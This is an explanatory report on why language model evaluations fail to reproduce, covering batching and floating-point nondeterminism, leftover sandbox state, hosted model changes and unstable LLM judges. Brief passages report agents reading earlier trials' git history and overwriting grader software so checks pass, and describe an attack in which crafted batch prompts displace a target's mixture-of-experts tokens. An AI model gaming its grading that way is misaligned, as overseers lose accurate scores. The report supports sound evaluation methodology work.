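# Reproducibility and hidden shared state in language model evaluations

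## What an evaluation pipeline shares between runs

To evaluate a language model, a program gives it a set of tasks, applies a grading rule to the results and reports a score, usually the share of tasks the model passed. Developers use these scores to compare models and decide on releases, and outside readers use them to judge safety claims. An evaluation is reproducible if repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result.

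It is difficult to repeat an evaluation under the same conditions because the score depends on the servers, files and software around the model as well as on the model itself. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of an answer. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Evaluators can record this limit for others to copy, but they often don't record other conditions, such as how busy the server was, what an earlier attempt left on the disk, or whether a web page had changed since the previous week.

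### One task, from prompt to score

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading what they return. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in which an agent must fix a security flaw that lets people log in with an empty password field.

The harness is the program that runs the whole test. It first builds a sandbox, a container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the faulty code. It then writes a prompt with the task description and a list of tools, and sends it to an endpoint, the network address at which a model answers requests. A server behind the endpoint computes the reply, often alongside requests from other customers. The reply contains a tool call, such as a request to read the login code. The harness carries out the call inside the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation and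 sends everything back to the endpoint. These steps may repeat dozens of times while the agent edits a file, runs the tests and edits again. Some tools connect to systems outside the sandbox to install a package or search the web.

When the agent stops or runs out of time, the grader checks its work. In Anthropic's example, the repaired program must reject empty and null passwords, and a judge (a language model that grades another model's output) rates the code's quality. The harness stores the verdict and may be running many other tasks on the same machine.

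A trial is one attempt at one task. A run is one complete pass through the task set, with one or more trials per task. Anthropic divides the harness into an evaluation harness, which hands out and grades tasks, and an agent harness, which relays the model's tool calls. Here "harness" refers to both, since either can carry state from one trial to the next.

Starting each trial in a fresh sandbox does not fully isolate it. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a memory benchmark for coding agents, keeps the hidden answers out of the container's files but does not claim network isolation, because the container must connect to the model. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), every trial starts in an empty workspace, but the agent's shell commands run on a shared host. Even proper containers can use host resources that are not counted toward their own usage, as *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended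 Version)* (2026) notes.

### Chance, shared state and contamination

Sampling alone can make two trials of the login task end differently. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score z, and the server draws one token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Unlikely tokens are drawn more often at high temperatures. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the top-scoring token approaches one, and servers treat a temperature of zero as an instruction to pick that token every time. This removes the random draw but not all variation, as Verma found. At higher temperatures, the draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed.

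A seed controls only the random number generator that receives it. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for automated network defence, found that the evaluation seeded the simulated network but not the defender's choices. Because of this uncontrolled randomness, the same command with the same seeds scored −196.5 and then −181. *Faster and Better?* (2026) reports a different problem in RoboTwin, a benchmark for robot control. Earlier trials can change later ones, because the same seed can place the clutter in a scene differently depending on how many episodes the process has already run.

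RoboTwin's episode count is an example of hidden shared state. Hidden shared state is anything outside the recorded input that links a run to another run or to outside traffic and can change the result. The recorded input is the prompt, task files, model name, settings and seeds. Hidden shared state may also link two trials within one run. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) defines a narrower condition, cross-unit separation, which holds when one trial cannot change another's relevant starting conditions or outcome. An evaluation can meet that condition and still depend on other users' traffic at the endpoint.

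Training-data contamination means that the model was trained on the tasks or their answers. That knowledge is stored in the model's weights, so a new sandbox or a different server doesn't remove it, and repeated runs can agree and still all overstate the model's ability. The remedy is new tasks, and *Contain, Conform, Compare* points to the SWE-rebench project, which keeps collecting them. Leftover state can look just like contamination from outside. An agent that fixes the login code at once may have memorised the fix or found the patch from an earlier trial, and a clean sandbox removes only the second advantage.

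### Bias and correlation

State left over from earlier runs can bias the average score. If every sandbox for a login task contains a patch from an earlier run, the pass rate rises, and running more trials only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated rate. Something similar happened in Anthropic's internal tests, where Claude read the git history of previous trials. Leftover output can also lower the pass rate by filling the disk.

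The way a harness records interrupted trials sometimes determines whether the score rises or falls. If the host runs short of memory and kills the containers with the heaviest work, counting those trials as failures lowers the score, while dropping them removes hard tasks from the average and may raise it. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* guards against such omissions by keeping a record of every attempted trial. This precaution seems to be uncommon. *Rollout Cards* (2026) audited 50 popular repositories of agent, evaluation and training code and found none that reports, alongside the score, how often trials failed.

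Correlation between trials can make the error bar too narrow even when it doesn't change the long-run average score. The factor by which it multiplies the variance of a score is called the design effect. The usual error bar assumes that trials are independent, so that lucky and unlucky ones largely cancel. But suppose a host is overloaded on half of all days, and on each of those days fifty trials time out together. A one-day run falls on either a good day or a bad one, so the spread among its trials doesn't show how much the score could change from one day to the next. Adding trials on the same day does little to fix this, but adding runs on other days helps. If the overload also lowers the long-run average, the score is biased as well.

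Conditions shared between trials can distort measures of consistency. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that passes 75% of its trials has a probability of 0.75³, or about 42%, of passing three independent trials. If the three trials share a condition that makes them always succeed or fail together, the probability is 75%, although the agent and its average pass rate are the same. Casheekar and Tangirala make the general point that when one trial changes the next, an evaluator can still compute such a figure, but it no longer describes independent attempts.

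### Polluters and victims

Software engineers have studied this problem for longer, as one cause of flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on unchanged code. In *Empirically revisiting the test independence assumption*, Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014) state the ideal that "no test should affect any other test's result".

*Flaky crusts* (Jones, 2014) describes two tests that each pass alone but can interfere when run together. One logs a user in and checks that a global variable is set to that user. The other checks that the variable is empty by default. If the login test runs first, the other fails because nothing has logged the user out.

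*iFixFlakies* (Shi, Lam and colleagues, 2019) would call the login test a polluter and the test that it breaks a victim. A cleaner is a test that resets the state when it runs between the two. By contrast, a brittle test fails alone and passes only after another test, the state-setter, has set up the state it needs. Of the 110 order-dependent tests the paper classified, 100 were victims and 10 were brittles.

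Estimates of how common order dependence is vary with how researchers look for it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014) inspected 201 code changes that probably repaired flaky tests and identified the cause in 161. Order dependence explained 19, compared with 74 for tests that failed to wait for a slow operation and 32 for faults between parallel threads. In *iDFlakies*, Lam, Oei and colleagues (2019) used a tool to run the test suites of 683 Java projects repeatedly, mostly in changed orders. It found 422 flaky tests in 82 projects and classed 50.5% of them as order-dependent. Luo's team counted only problems that developers had noticed and fixed, so its lower share may partly reflect how rarely developers shuffle their test suites. Evaluators who always run their tasks in one order can miss order dependence for the same reason.

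The same mechanism applies to agents. Casheekar and Tangirala replayed fixed tool calls, with no model involved, in 200 pairs of trials. The first trial asked a local service to write a value after a delay, and the second began with fresh task files but used the same service. The first trial's write changed the second trial's score in all 150 pairs with a delay above zero and in none of the other 50. The number fell to 0 of 200 when each trial kept its values under separate names, and also when the harness waited for the write to finish, restored the service and checked it. Since the experimenters built the delay in, the counts show that a late write can change a later trial's score, but they don't measure how often this happens in real benchmarks.

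The standard fix for order-dependent tests, setting up or cleaning the shared state around each test, also applies to evaluations. Developers fixed 14 of Luo's 19 order-dependent cases this way. In 10 of the 19, the shared state was outside the program's memory, for example in a file or a network port, so comparing memory before and after a test would miss it. *NIODebugger* adds a check that takes little work. It runs a test twice in the same environment, which exposes tests that pollute their own next attempt. An evaluation with several trials per task can be checked the same way.

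A few reruns can show that a software test is order-dependent, because such a test gives the same result every time in a given order. Lam and colleagues' tool labels a failing test order-dependent if it fails again in the same order and passes in the original one. But if an agent passes a task half the time regardless of order, then after a first failure it has a 0.5 × 0.5 chance of failing again and then passing, so this rule would give a false positive in a quarter of cases. Showing an order effect with language models therefore requires a difference in pass rates over many trials.

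Fixing the order also gives an evaluator less control than it gives a software tester, because the evaluator can't control when other customers send requests to a hosted endpoint. The closest parallel among software tests is a test with a two-second time limit that failed when the machine was busy, which Lam and colleagues did not class as order-dependent. The ratio of ten victims to one brittle also shouldn't be applied to agent evaluations. An agent lists directories and reads logs as part of its job, so it is more likely than a unit test to find and use leftover state that helps it.

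### Where state can sit

Between the prompt and the score there are at least ten places where one trial can meet another, or meet the outside world.

| Place | What persists | Who writes it | Who reads it | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch on the inference server | Nothing lasting, only the current mix of requests | All customers sending at that moment | Every request in the batch | No obvious direction |
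| Prefix cache | Intermediate results for the start of a prompt | Earlier requests with the same opening | Later requests with that opening | Little net change in Verma's tests |
| Response cache and stored grades | Complete answers and verdicts | The harness in an earlier run | The harness in a later run | Repeats the old score, high or low |
| Rate limit | Quota already spent | Every program on the account | The harness | Lowers it if refused calls count as failures |
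| Host machine | Load, used memory, full disks | All containers on the host | All containers on the host | Usually lowers it |
| Sandbox files | Edited code, logs, git history | The agent in an earlier trial | A later agent, the grader | Raises it if a solution remains, lowers it if damage does |
| Databases and online accounts | Records, unfinished writes | Tool calls of earlier trials | Later trials, the grader | Either |
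| Agent memory | Notes from past tasks | The agent | The same agent later | Raises it if the notes fit the task, lowers it if they mislead |
| Web pages and packages | Page contents, software versions | Outside authors, sometimes agents | Search and installation tools | Raises it if a page gives the answer, lowers it if an update breaks the task |
| Grader's environment | Grading software, answer files | The task's author, or an agent with access | The grader, or an agent with access | Usually raises it |

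Apart from Verma's result, these directions follow from the mechanism and could be wrong in a particular case. For the last row, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes agents that can overwrite the judge's software because agent and grader share a container, so the check returns a pass whatever the agent did. This is a security flaw within one trial, and it becomes hidden shared state only if the altered software survives into the next trial.

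Benchmark documentation rarely shows which of these routes the designers have closed. Casheekar and Tangirala read the public sources for ten agent benchmarks. Eight state explicitly how they reset or deliberately keep state, but only three give explicit evidence that trials can count as separate. One reviewer did the coding, and the ten are a selection, so the result points to a problem but doesn't establish how common it is.

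### Three meanings of "reproducible"

In the strictest sense, a run is reproducible if the model writes exactly the same tokens again. A looser sense requires the same pass or fail result on each task, and the flip rate measures the share of tasks whose result differs between two runs. The loosest sense requires only the same score within a stated error.

Turning on a server's prefix cache can change much of a model's output while barely changing its accuracy. Verma put 1,000 mathematics questions to Qwen3-8B at temperature zero, once with the cache off and once with it on. The text differed on 46.9% of the questions. The answer went from correct to wrong on 1.5% and from wrong to correct on about 1.4%, a flip rate near 3%. Accuracy changed by a tenth of a percentage point. Agents probably have a higher flip rate, since one different command early in a trial changes everything the model reads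 afterwards.

An agent can produce identical tokens in two runs and receive different grades. In Casheekar and Tangirala's replay, the tool calls were the same every time, but the grade changed with the state of the service.

Repeating the grading can change many individual verdicts while barely changing the overall score. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts and repeated the comparison at temperature zero on a pinned model version. The overall score changed by about one point on a scale of 100, but 21.2% of prompts changed between win, tie and loss. These changes mostly cancelled out because similar numbers went in each direction.

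What an evaluator needs therefore depends on the claim:

- **"Model A scores higher than model B"** needs a stable score, with an error smaller than the gap. Crowded rankings are harder: three unchanged repeats of Yorke's default setup placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th of 28.
- **"The new version broke this task", or "this answer is unsafe"** needs a stable result on the single item. The same goes for verdicts that serve as training labels. Where single results flip, a pass rate over many trials of that item is the honest substitute.
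- **"This exact transcript came from this model under these settings"** needs identical tokens, and for an agent identical tool results as well. So does a search for the first point at which two software versions diverge.

None of the three makes a score correct. If every sandbox holds the old patch, the login task may pass in every run, and the result will look stable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) measured how consistently models recover the structure of a prompt, then checked their answers against the known structure. Mistral Large 3 was more consistent than the far smaller Ministral 3 8B but less accurate.

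## Concurrent requests and batching on the inference server

A server that always picks the top-scoring token can still give different answers to the same prompt, because the scores depend slightly on which other requests it is processing. This can happen even when the settings and seed are the same, and the reply contains no record of the server's load.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each addition. This makes the total depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits, and a token's score is the sum of 10.0 and seven terms of 0.04. Working from left to right, it computes 10.0 + 0.04 = 10.04 and rounds this to 10.0. The same happens with every later term, so the total is 10.0. Now suppose two processor cores share the work. The first adds the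 first four numbers and gets 10.0. The second adds the remaining four and gets 0.16. Together they make 10.16, which rounds to 10.2. If a rival token has a score of 10.1, it wins in the first case and loses in the second. (The exact sum is 10.28, so both totals are wrong.)

Real servers keep more digits than this, but not many more. BF16, a common format, uses 16 bits per number, and only seven of them hold the binary digits after the leading digit. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, while adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives exactly 1.0. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

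The load on the server determines the order of addition. A graphics processor (GPU) works fastest when all its cores are busy, so the server groups waiting requests into a batch and processes them together. Batches are larger at busy times. A kernel (a routine that runs on the GPU) can give each core whole sums to compute when the batch is large. Doing this with a small batch would leave cores idle, so the kernel may instead split each sum between several cores and combine the partial totals, as in the example above. Serving software also switches between kernels according to batch size. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that two kernels can round the same sum differently even if each adds in a fixed order.

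Researchers have disagreed about the cause. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads inside the GPU, which would make results vary even on an idle server. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quotes and rejects this explanation. It reports that the kernels used to generate text rarely depend on which thread finishes first, and that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits each time. On this account, the same set of requests should give the same outputs, and the variation one customer sees comes from other customers' traffic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) provide independent support in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They ran each text alone twice before running it in a batch, and the model chose the same tokens in both solo runs in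 every valid experiment.

Rounding changes the top token only when two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared the top tokens of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 changes were among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart.

If a rate of 0.19% per token applied independently at every step, about 85% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one change, and from that point on the model would be continuing a different text. Fine-tuning the model to widen the gap between its top two tokens reduced the share of grade-school mathematics answers that differed between batch sizes from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. An evaluator can't use this method anyway, because the fine-tuned model is no longer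 the one under test.

The effect can also disappear at particular text lengths and batch sizes. In another of their tests, the gaps between leading scores for 512-token texts were the same whether the texts ran alone or in batches of 8, 16 or 32. At 384 tokens, a batch of 32 still made no difference, but a batch of 8 changed the gap at 53.5% of steps. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) also found groups of batch sizes that gave identical results in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. In one sweep by Verma, a batch of 8 identical prompts changed the answer from the 58th token onwards, while batches of 32 and 128 did not. Repeat sweeps gave different counts of distinct answers. An evaluator who tests one prompt length at one batch size may therefore see identical results and wrongly conclude that the server is stable.

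### How much the answers change

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they split between 992 that gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight that gave it as "New York City".

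Both birthplaces are correct, so a grader checking that fact would have passed all 1,000 answers. The experiment shows how easily the text changes, but not how much a score would change, because it used one prompt and no grader. Xin and colleagues came closer to measuring that by changing only the load on SGLang, another open-source serving engine. The answer changed on 33 of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. The flip rate is at most 2.5%, and may be lower because some wrong answers probably changed into other wrong answers.

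When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for a request in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. In attention, where the model combines information from earlier tokens, a standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 because four cores are free. The batch-invariant kernel always divides them into three parts of 256 and a last part of 232, so the number of free cores no longer affects the rounding. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is using one kernel configuration for every batch size, which reduced speed by about 20% in the company's test.

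### Precision, hardware and long reasoning

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS) measured the effect on benchmark scores. It tested four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer. The table gives the standard deviations across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The standard deviations for output length are averaged over the problems.

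| Model | Accuracy in BF16 (points) | Accuracy in FP16 (points) | Accuracy in FP32 (points) | Answer length in BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The largest figures, which the paper's abstract describes as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length, are standard deviations, so the extremes are further apart. With a standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 configurations, the best and worst accuracies differ by at least 17 points. AIME'24 exaggerates the variation because each question is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points.

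These figures also combine the effects of batch size and hardware, so they don't isolate the effect of server load. When Yuan and colleagues separated the factors, token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, working with a smaller model, found that the typical size of the disturbance changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. Neither result is a good reason to treat large batches as safe.

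Reasoning models are affected most because they write more and because their leading tokens are often close in probability. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another configuration, "have" rose to 46.65% and "know" fell to 46.64%. A change like this early in a chain of reasoning can lead to a different line of argument. However, the comparison with other models is not quite even, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, which also limited how much the others' output lengths could vary.

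FP32 nearly removed the differences. On MATH500, over 90% of the Qwen-based reasoning model's answers diverged between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Because FP32 doubles memory use and running time, the researchers built LayerCast, which stores the weights of most layers in BF16 but converts them to FP32 for each calculation. LayerCast kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

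Higher precision makes rounding errors smaller but doesn't fix the order of addition. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven matrix multiplications with LayerCast's method on three types of GPU, and none gave identical bits on all three. The differences were tiny, so the chosen tokens usually agreed but were not guaranteed to. The paper's alternative, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of addition and avoids the GPU's specialised matrix units, whose rounding differs between generations. With ReproFuse, all seven results matched exactly on the three types of GPU, and it ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It covers only the model's linear layers, so attention and other steps could still differ between GPUs.

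### Competition for experts

In mixture-of-experts models, other requests in a batch may be able to change an answer by affecting which subnetworks process its tokens. A router sends each token to a few of these subnetworks, called experts, which all requests in the batch share. If the system limits how many tokens an expert can accept, a token that arrives when its expert is full must go to another expert or skip that step. This changes which weights process the token, so the effect can be much larger than a rounding error, and FP32 doesn't prevent it.

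Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that an attacker could exploit this. They give the usual limit per expert as

capacity = round(k × C × B × T / n),

where each token uses k of the n experts, the batch holds B prompts of T tokens, and C is a slack factor. They used the open model Mixtral-8×7B, which sends each token to two of eight experts, with eight prompts of 12 tokens. An even spread would give each expert 24 tokens, and C = 1.6 allowed it 38. The target prompt asked for 1 + 1, and the researchers searched for seven other prompts that would fill an expert the target needed. Once they succeeded, a token from the target lost its place and the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

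This attack was a proof of concept under conditions that favored the attacker. The researchers chose all the other prompts in the batch and put the target last, where the router had the least room left for it. The attack worked with C at 0.8 and 1.6 but failed at 2 and above. The researchers had to add the limit because Mixtral's default code has none and the attack fails without one. Ordinary traffic would rarely fill an expert so precisely, but it could displace a token where the limit is tight.

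Current serving systems still allow this only if they set such a limit, and the evidence on whether they do is indirect. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation lists DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-30B-A3B and other mixture-of-experts models as tested in its batch-invariant mode. Xin and colleagues also made Qwen3-30B-A3B batch-invariant in both vLLM and SGLang by controlling only the kernels. Both results would be unlikely if one request's tokens could displace another's, so these engines probably don't drop tokens for those models. However, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes dropping tokens at capacity as common in production routers, but doesn't distinguish training from serving. Outside evaluators can't inspect a closed model's router, so they can't rule out token dropping there.

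Newer proposals would deliberately make expert choice depend on the batch, because loading many different experts from memory slows the server. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) guarantees each token its highest-ranked experts and chooses the others based partly on the rest of the batch. *BASE* (2026) caps the number of experts that the server loads for a whole batch, and *XShare* (2026) also selects experts at batch level. If an operator adopted one of these methods, an answer would depend on the other requests in its batch even with exact arithmetic, and batch-invariant kernels couldn't remove that dependence.

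### Options for an evaluator who runs the server

A deterministic mode is the most direct control. vLLM's mode, which its documentation still labels as beta, is enabled with a single environment setting. It supports Nvidia GPUs of compute capability 8.0 or higher (the A100's generation onwards), three families of AMD Instinct GPU, and Intel GPUs with one attention kernel. When a model is spread over several GPUs, the mode doesn't yet support certain data sizes, though none of the models on vLLM's tested list uses those sizes. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documentation describes a similar switch, with attention kernels for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei Ascend hardware. SGLang can also repeat random draws at temperatures above zero if each request carries the same seed.

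LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported the first results for SGLang's mode. In 50 trials with varying batches, one prompt produced up to 18 distinct outputs in normal operation and exactly one with the mode on. Estimates of the cost have varied widely:

| Source | Model and hardware | Engine | Cost of determinism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | Modified vLLM | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers |
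| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | SGLang | 34.35% slower on average with two of its three attention kernels |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four GPUs | SGLang | 1.59 to 6.34 times the time per output token |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four GPUs | vLLM | 2.83 to 10.3 times the time per output token |

The newer figures are higher partly because they come from larger models on several GPUs under realistic traffic. Xin and colleagues were also comparing the modes with their own system, Detent, which keeps faster kernels but stops the batch from affecting which kernel runs. They report that Detent takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token when tuned for each load. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also claims minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels that DeepSeek built for its own model. If others confirm these results, the slowdown will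 be a weaker reason to leave determinism off.

Switching a mode on doesn't guarantee it works for the model under test. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared complete sets of token scores bit by bit. For Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in every comparison, and so did SGLang's with one attention kernel. With another kernel, SGLang's mode matched across different batches, but it matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between scores computed while writing a text and scores computed while rereading it. For Gemma 3 4B, both modes failed some comparisons of every kind. vLLM's matched in 193 or 242 of 296 batch comparisons, depending on the attention kernel. A mismatch in the last bits doesn't necessarily change a token, however. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, so checking that list is a sensible first step. The second is a replay test, which sends the same prompts alone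 and then under heavy mixed load, at the prompt lengths the evaluation uses.

Even with batch-invariant mode working, results repeat only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM, according to vLLM's *Reproducibility* documentation. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* adds that batch-invariant kernels don't remove the differences that come from splitting the model across a different number of GPUs. A second laboratory therefore needs to match the hardware and software as well as the batch-invariance setting.

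Higher precision suits an evaluator who expects others to repeat the test on different GPUs and can accept rare differences. Apart from its cost, the drawback is that the FP32 version can answer differently from the BF16 version that a developer may serve to customers. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared the two 16-bit formats and found that switching between them changed 49–100% of answers at temperature zero, depending on the model and benchmark. They also tried recomputing only the model's last layer in FP32 when two tokens had close scores, which takes less compute than running the whole model in FP32. This helped at batch sizes below four, but not at eight or above.

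Keeping batches the same between runs removes the need for special kernels. When vLLM processes a prepared list of prompts offline, a setting makes its scheduling deterministic, so the same list forms the same batches each time. Adding or removing one prompt may regroup the others. The method works poorly for agents, whose next requests arrive whenever their tools finish. Processing one request at a time avoids the grouping problem, but it wastes most of the GPU's capacity and may still not make results reproducible. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested several engines at batch size one and temperature zero with twelve seeds. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the reference library gave one reasoning model the same accuracy every time, while vLLM's results varied by ±2.56 points. One possible cause is the reuse of results from earlier prompts. The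 same study found gaps of up to 16.6 points between engines, partly because of their default settings, so an evaluator should settle on one engine before trying to control batching.

When a claim concerns an average score, measuring the noise is often enough. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a temperature above zero, running each problem several times, and reporting the mean with an error bar. They ran a Qwen-based reasoning model on AIME'24 in BF16 with different batch sizes and GPU counts. The standard deviation of its score across these settings was 1.7 points with 16 samples per problem and 0.37 points with 64. The repeats should cover both quiet and busy periods on the server. The prompts must also match token for token. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight showed differences that looked like hardware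 noise.

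## Hosted models that change behind a fixed name

An evaluator who uses a hosted model can't choose the GPU, switch on a deterministic mode or limit other customers' traffic. The evaluator requests a model by name, and the operator decides how to run it. The operator can change how the model runs during an evaluation without changing its name.

### What the name leaves out

One model may run on several kinds of hardware. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) lists three for Claude: Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic aims for equal quality on all of them, but a reply doesn't show which kind of hardware produced it.

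Operators can also quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and money. *Silent Updates* (2026) looked at seven hosting providers and found that only Together AI publishes this setting for each model. Together AI serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights at a precision it doesn't disclose. Hosts may also add their own software. Microsoft's Azure, unlike OpenAI's own service, filters the content of GPT-5's requests and replies by default, which could change the result of a safety test.

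Sometimes an evaluator has to switch hosts to repeat an old test. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it for another 143 days.

Scores differ between hosts. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 endpoints that serve gpt-oss-120b and lists accuracies from 41.5% to 51.0% on the 2025 AIME problems. A caption in the paper gives a wider gap, 12.5 points, and attributes it to faster versions that use 8-bit numbers. As with AIME'24, the problem set is so small that some of the gap may be chance.

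A software update can have a similar effect to a change of host. When Pape and colleagues served Llama 3.1 8B through the Ollama engine, its answers to hard science questions diverged from the reference library's as early as the 12th token. An operator that replaces its engine could cause the same kind of shift, and the evaluator would see only the new answers.

### A judge that couldn't repeat its rankings

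In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to know how well a model can tell from a partly written solution whether the final answer will be right. They never got to that question because their judge failed the stability tests they had set.

In the first campaign, GPT-4o mini wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge was a dated version of Qwen3.7-Plus, running at temperature zero on a shared endpoint. Zhu and Zhang showed it a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of each solution, and calculated its estimate of whether the answer was correct from the probabilities it gave to two labels, A and B. In an early version, swapping the meanings of A and B tended to reverse the ranking of the four solutions, with a median correlation of −0.632. Zhu and Zhang therefore asked every question twice, swapping the labels the second time, and averaged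 the results.

They then repeated a tenth of the measurements and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.400, short of the required 0.90, and 29 of 31 usable groups were below the threshold. Yet the median change in the individual probabilities was only 0.0067, within the permitted 0.03.

The rankings collapsed because the solutions were almost tied. The median gap between the two closest solutions in a group was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, far smaller than the usual change between repetitions, and 12 of 32 groups contained exact ties. In 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so there was little to rank. More sampling wouldn't have helped. Zhu and Zhang simulated an older version of the method with up to 500 samples per measurement, or 748,000 calls in all, and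 it failed the test in all 500 attempts.

The second campaign asked the judge to rank ten solutions in a single reply. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests and resent the same bytes at least a day later. The full ranking matched in 78 cases, below the threshold of 99. All the recorded metadata, including the model name, was the same on both days.

In half of the 22 rankings that changed, the only difference was that two neighbouring solutions swapped places. The same replays agreed on first place 95% of the time and on the order of any two solutions 98.6% of the time. An evaluator who needs only the winner could therefore accept this judge for some purposes, but has to choose that measure before seeing the three figures, because choosing it afterwards would make almost any judge look stable.

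The two campaigns involved 52,988 request attempts, including development work and failed calls. The main results are based on 31 groups and 100 replays. Zhu and Zhang preregistered the tests, fixing the rules before collecting the data, but they settled some of the second campaign's calibration after seeing two development results. They chose both thresholds without first measuring the judge's normal variation. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the calls would have shown that neither threshold could be met.

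### Waiting, switching providers and self-hosting

Zhu and Zhang first called the changed rankings "overnight drift", then tested whether the judge changed more overnight than within a day. They sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days and found the judge about as inconsistent within a day as between days. Median agreement was 0.805 between two passes on the same day and 0.800 between passes on different days. A repeat over five days gave 0.815 and 0.810.

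Same-day agreement varied, however, from 0.78 to 0.825 over the five days. That range is wider than the 0.03 that Zhu and Zhang had defined as negligible, and nothing they recorded would have identified the worst day in advance.

Changing provider didn't solve the problem either. Zhu and Zhang sent the same set of requests to four services, 4,000 calls in total. They also checked the system fingerprint, a code that some services return to identify the configuration behind a reply.

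| Model | Median same-day agreement | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.879 | One constant value |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.850 | 19 values in one day's calls |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.775 | Absent |
| Mistral Small | 0.740 | Absent |

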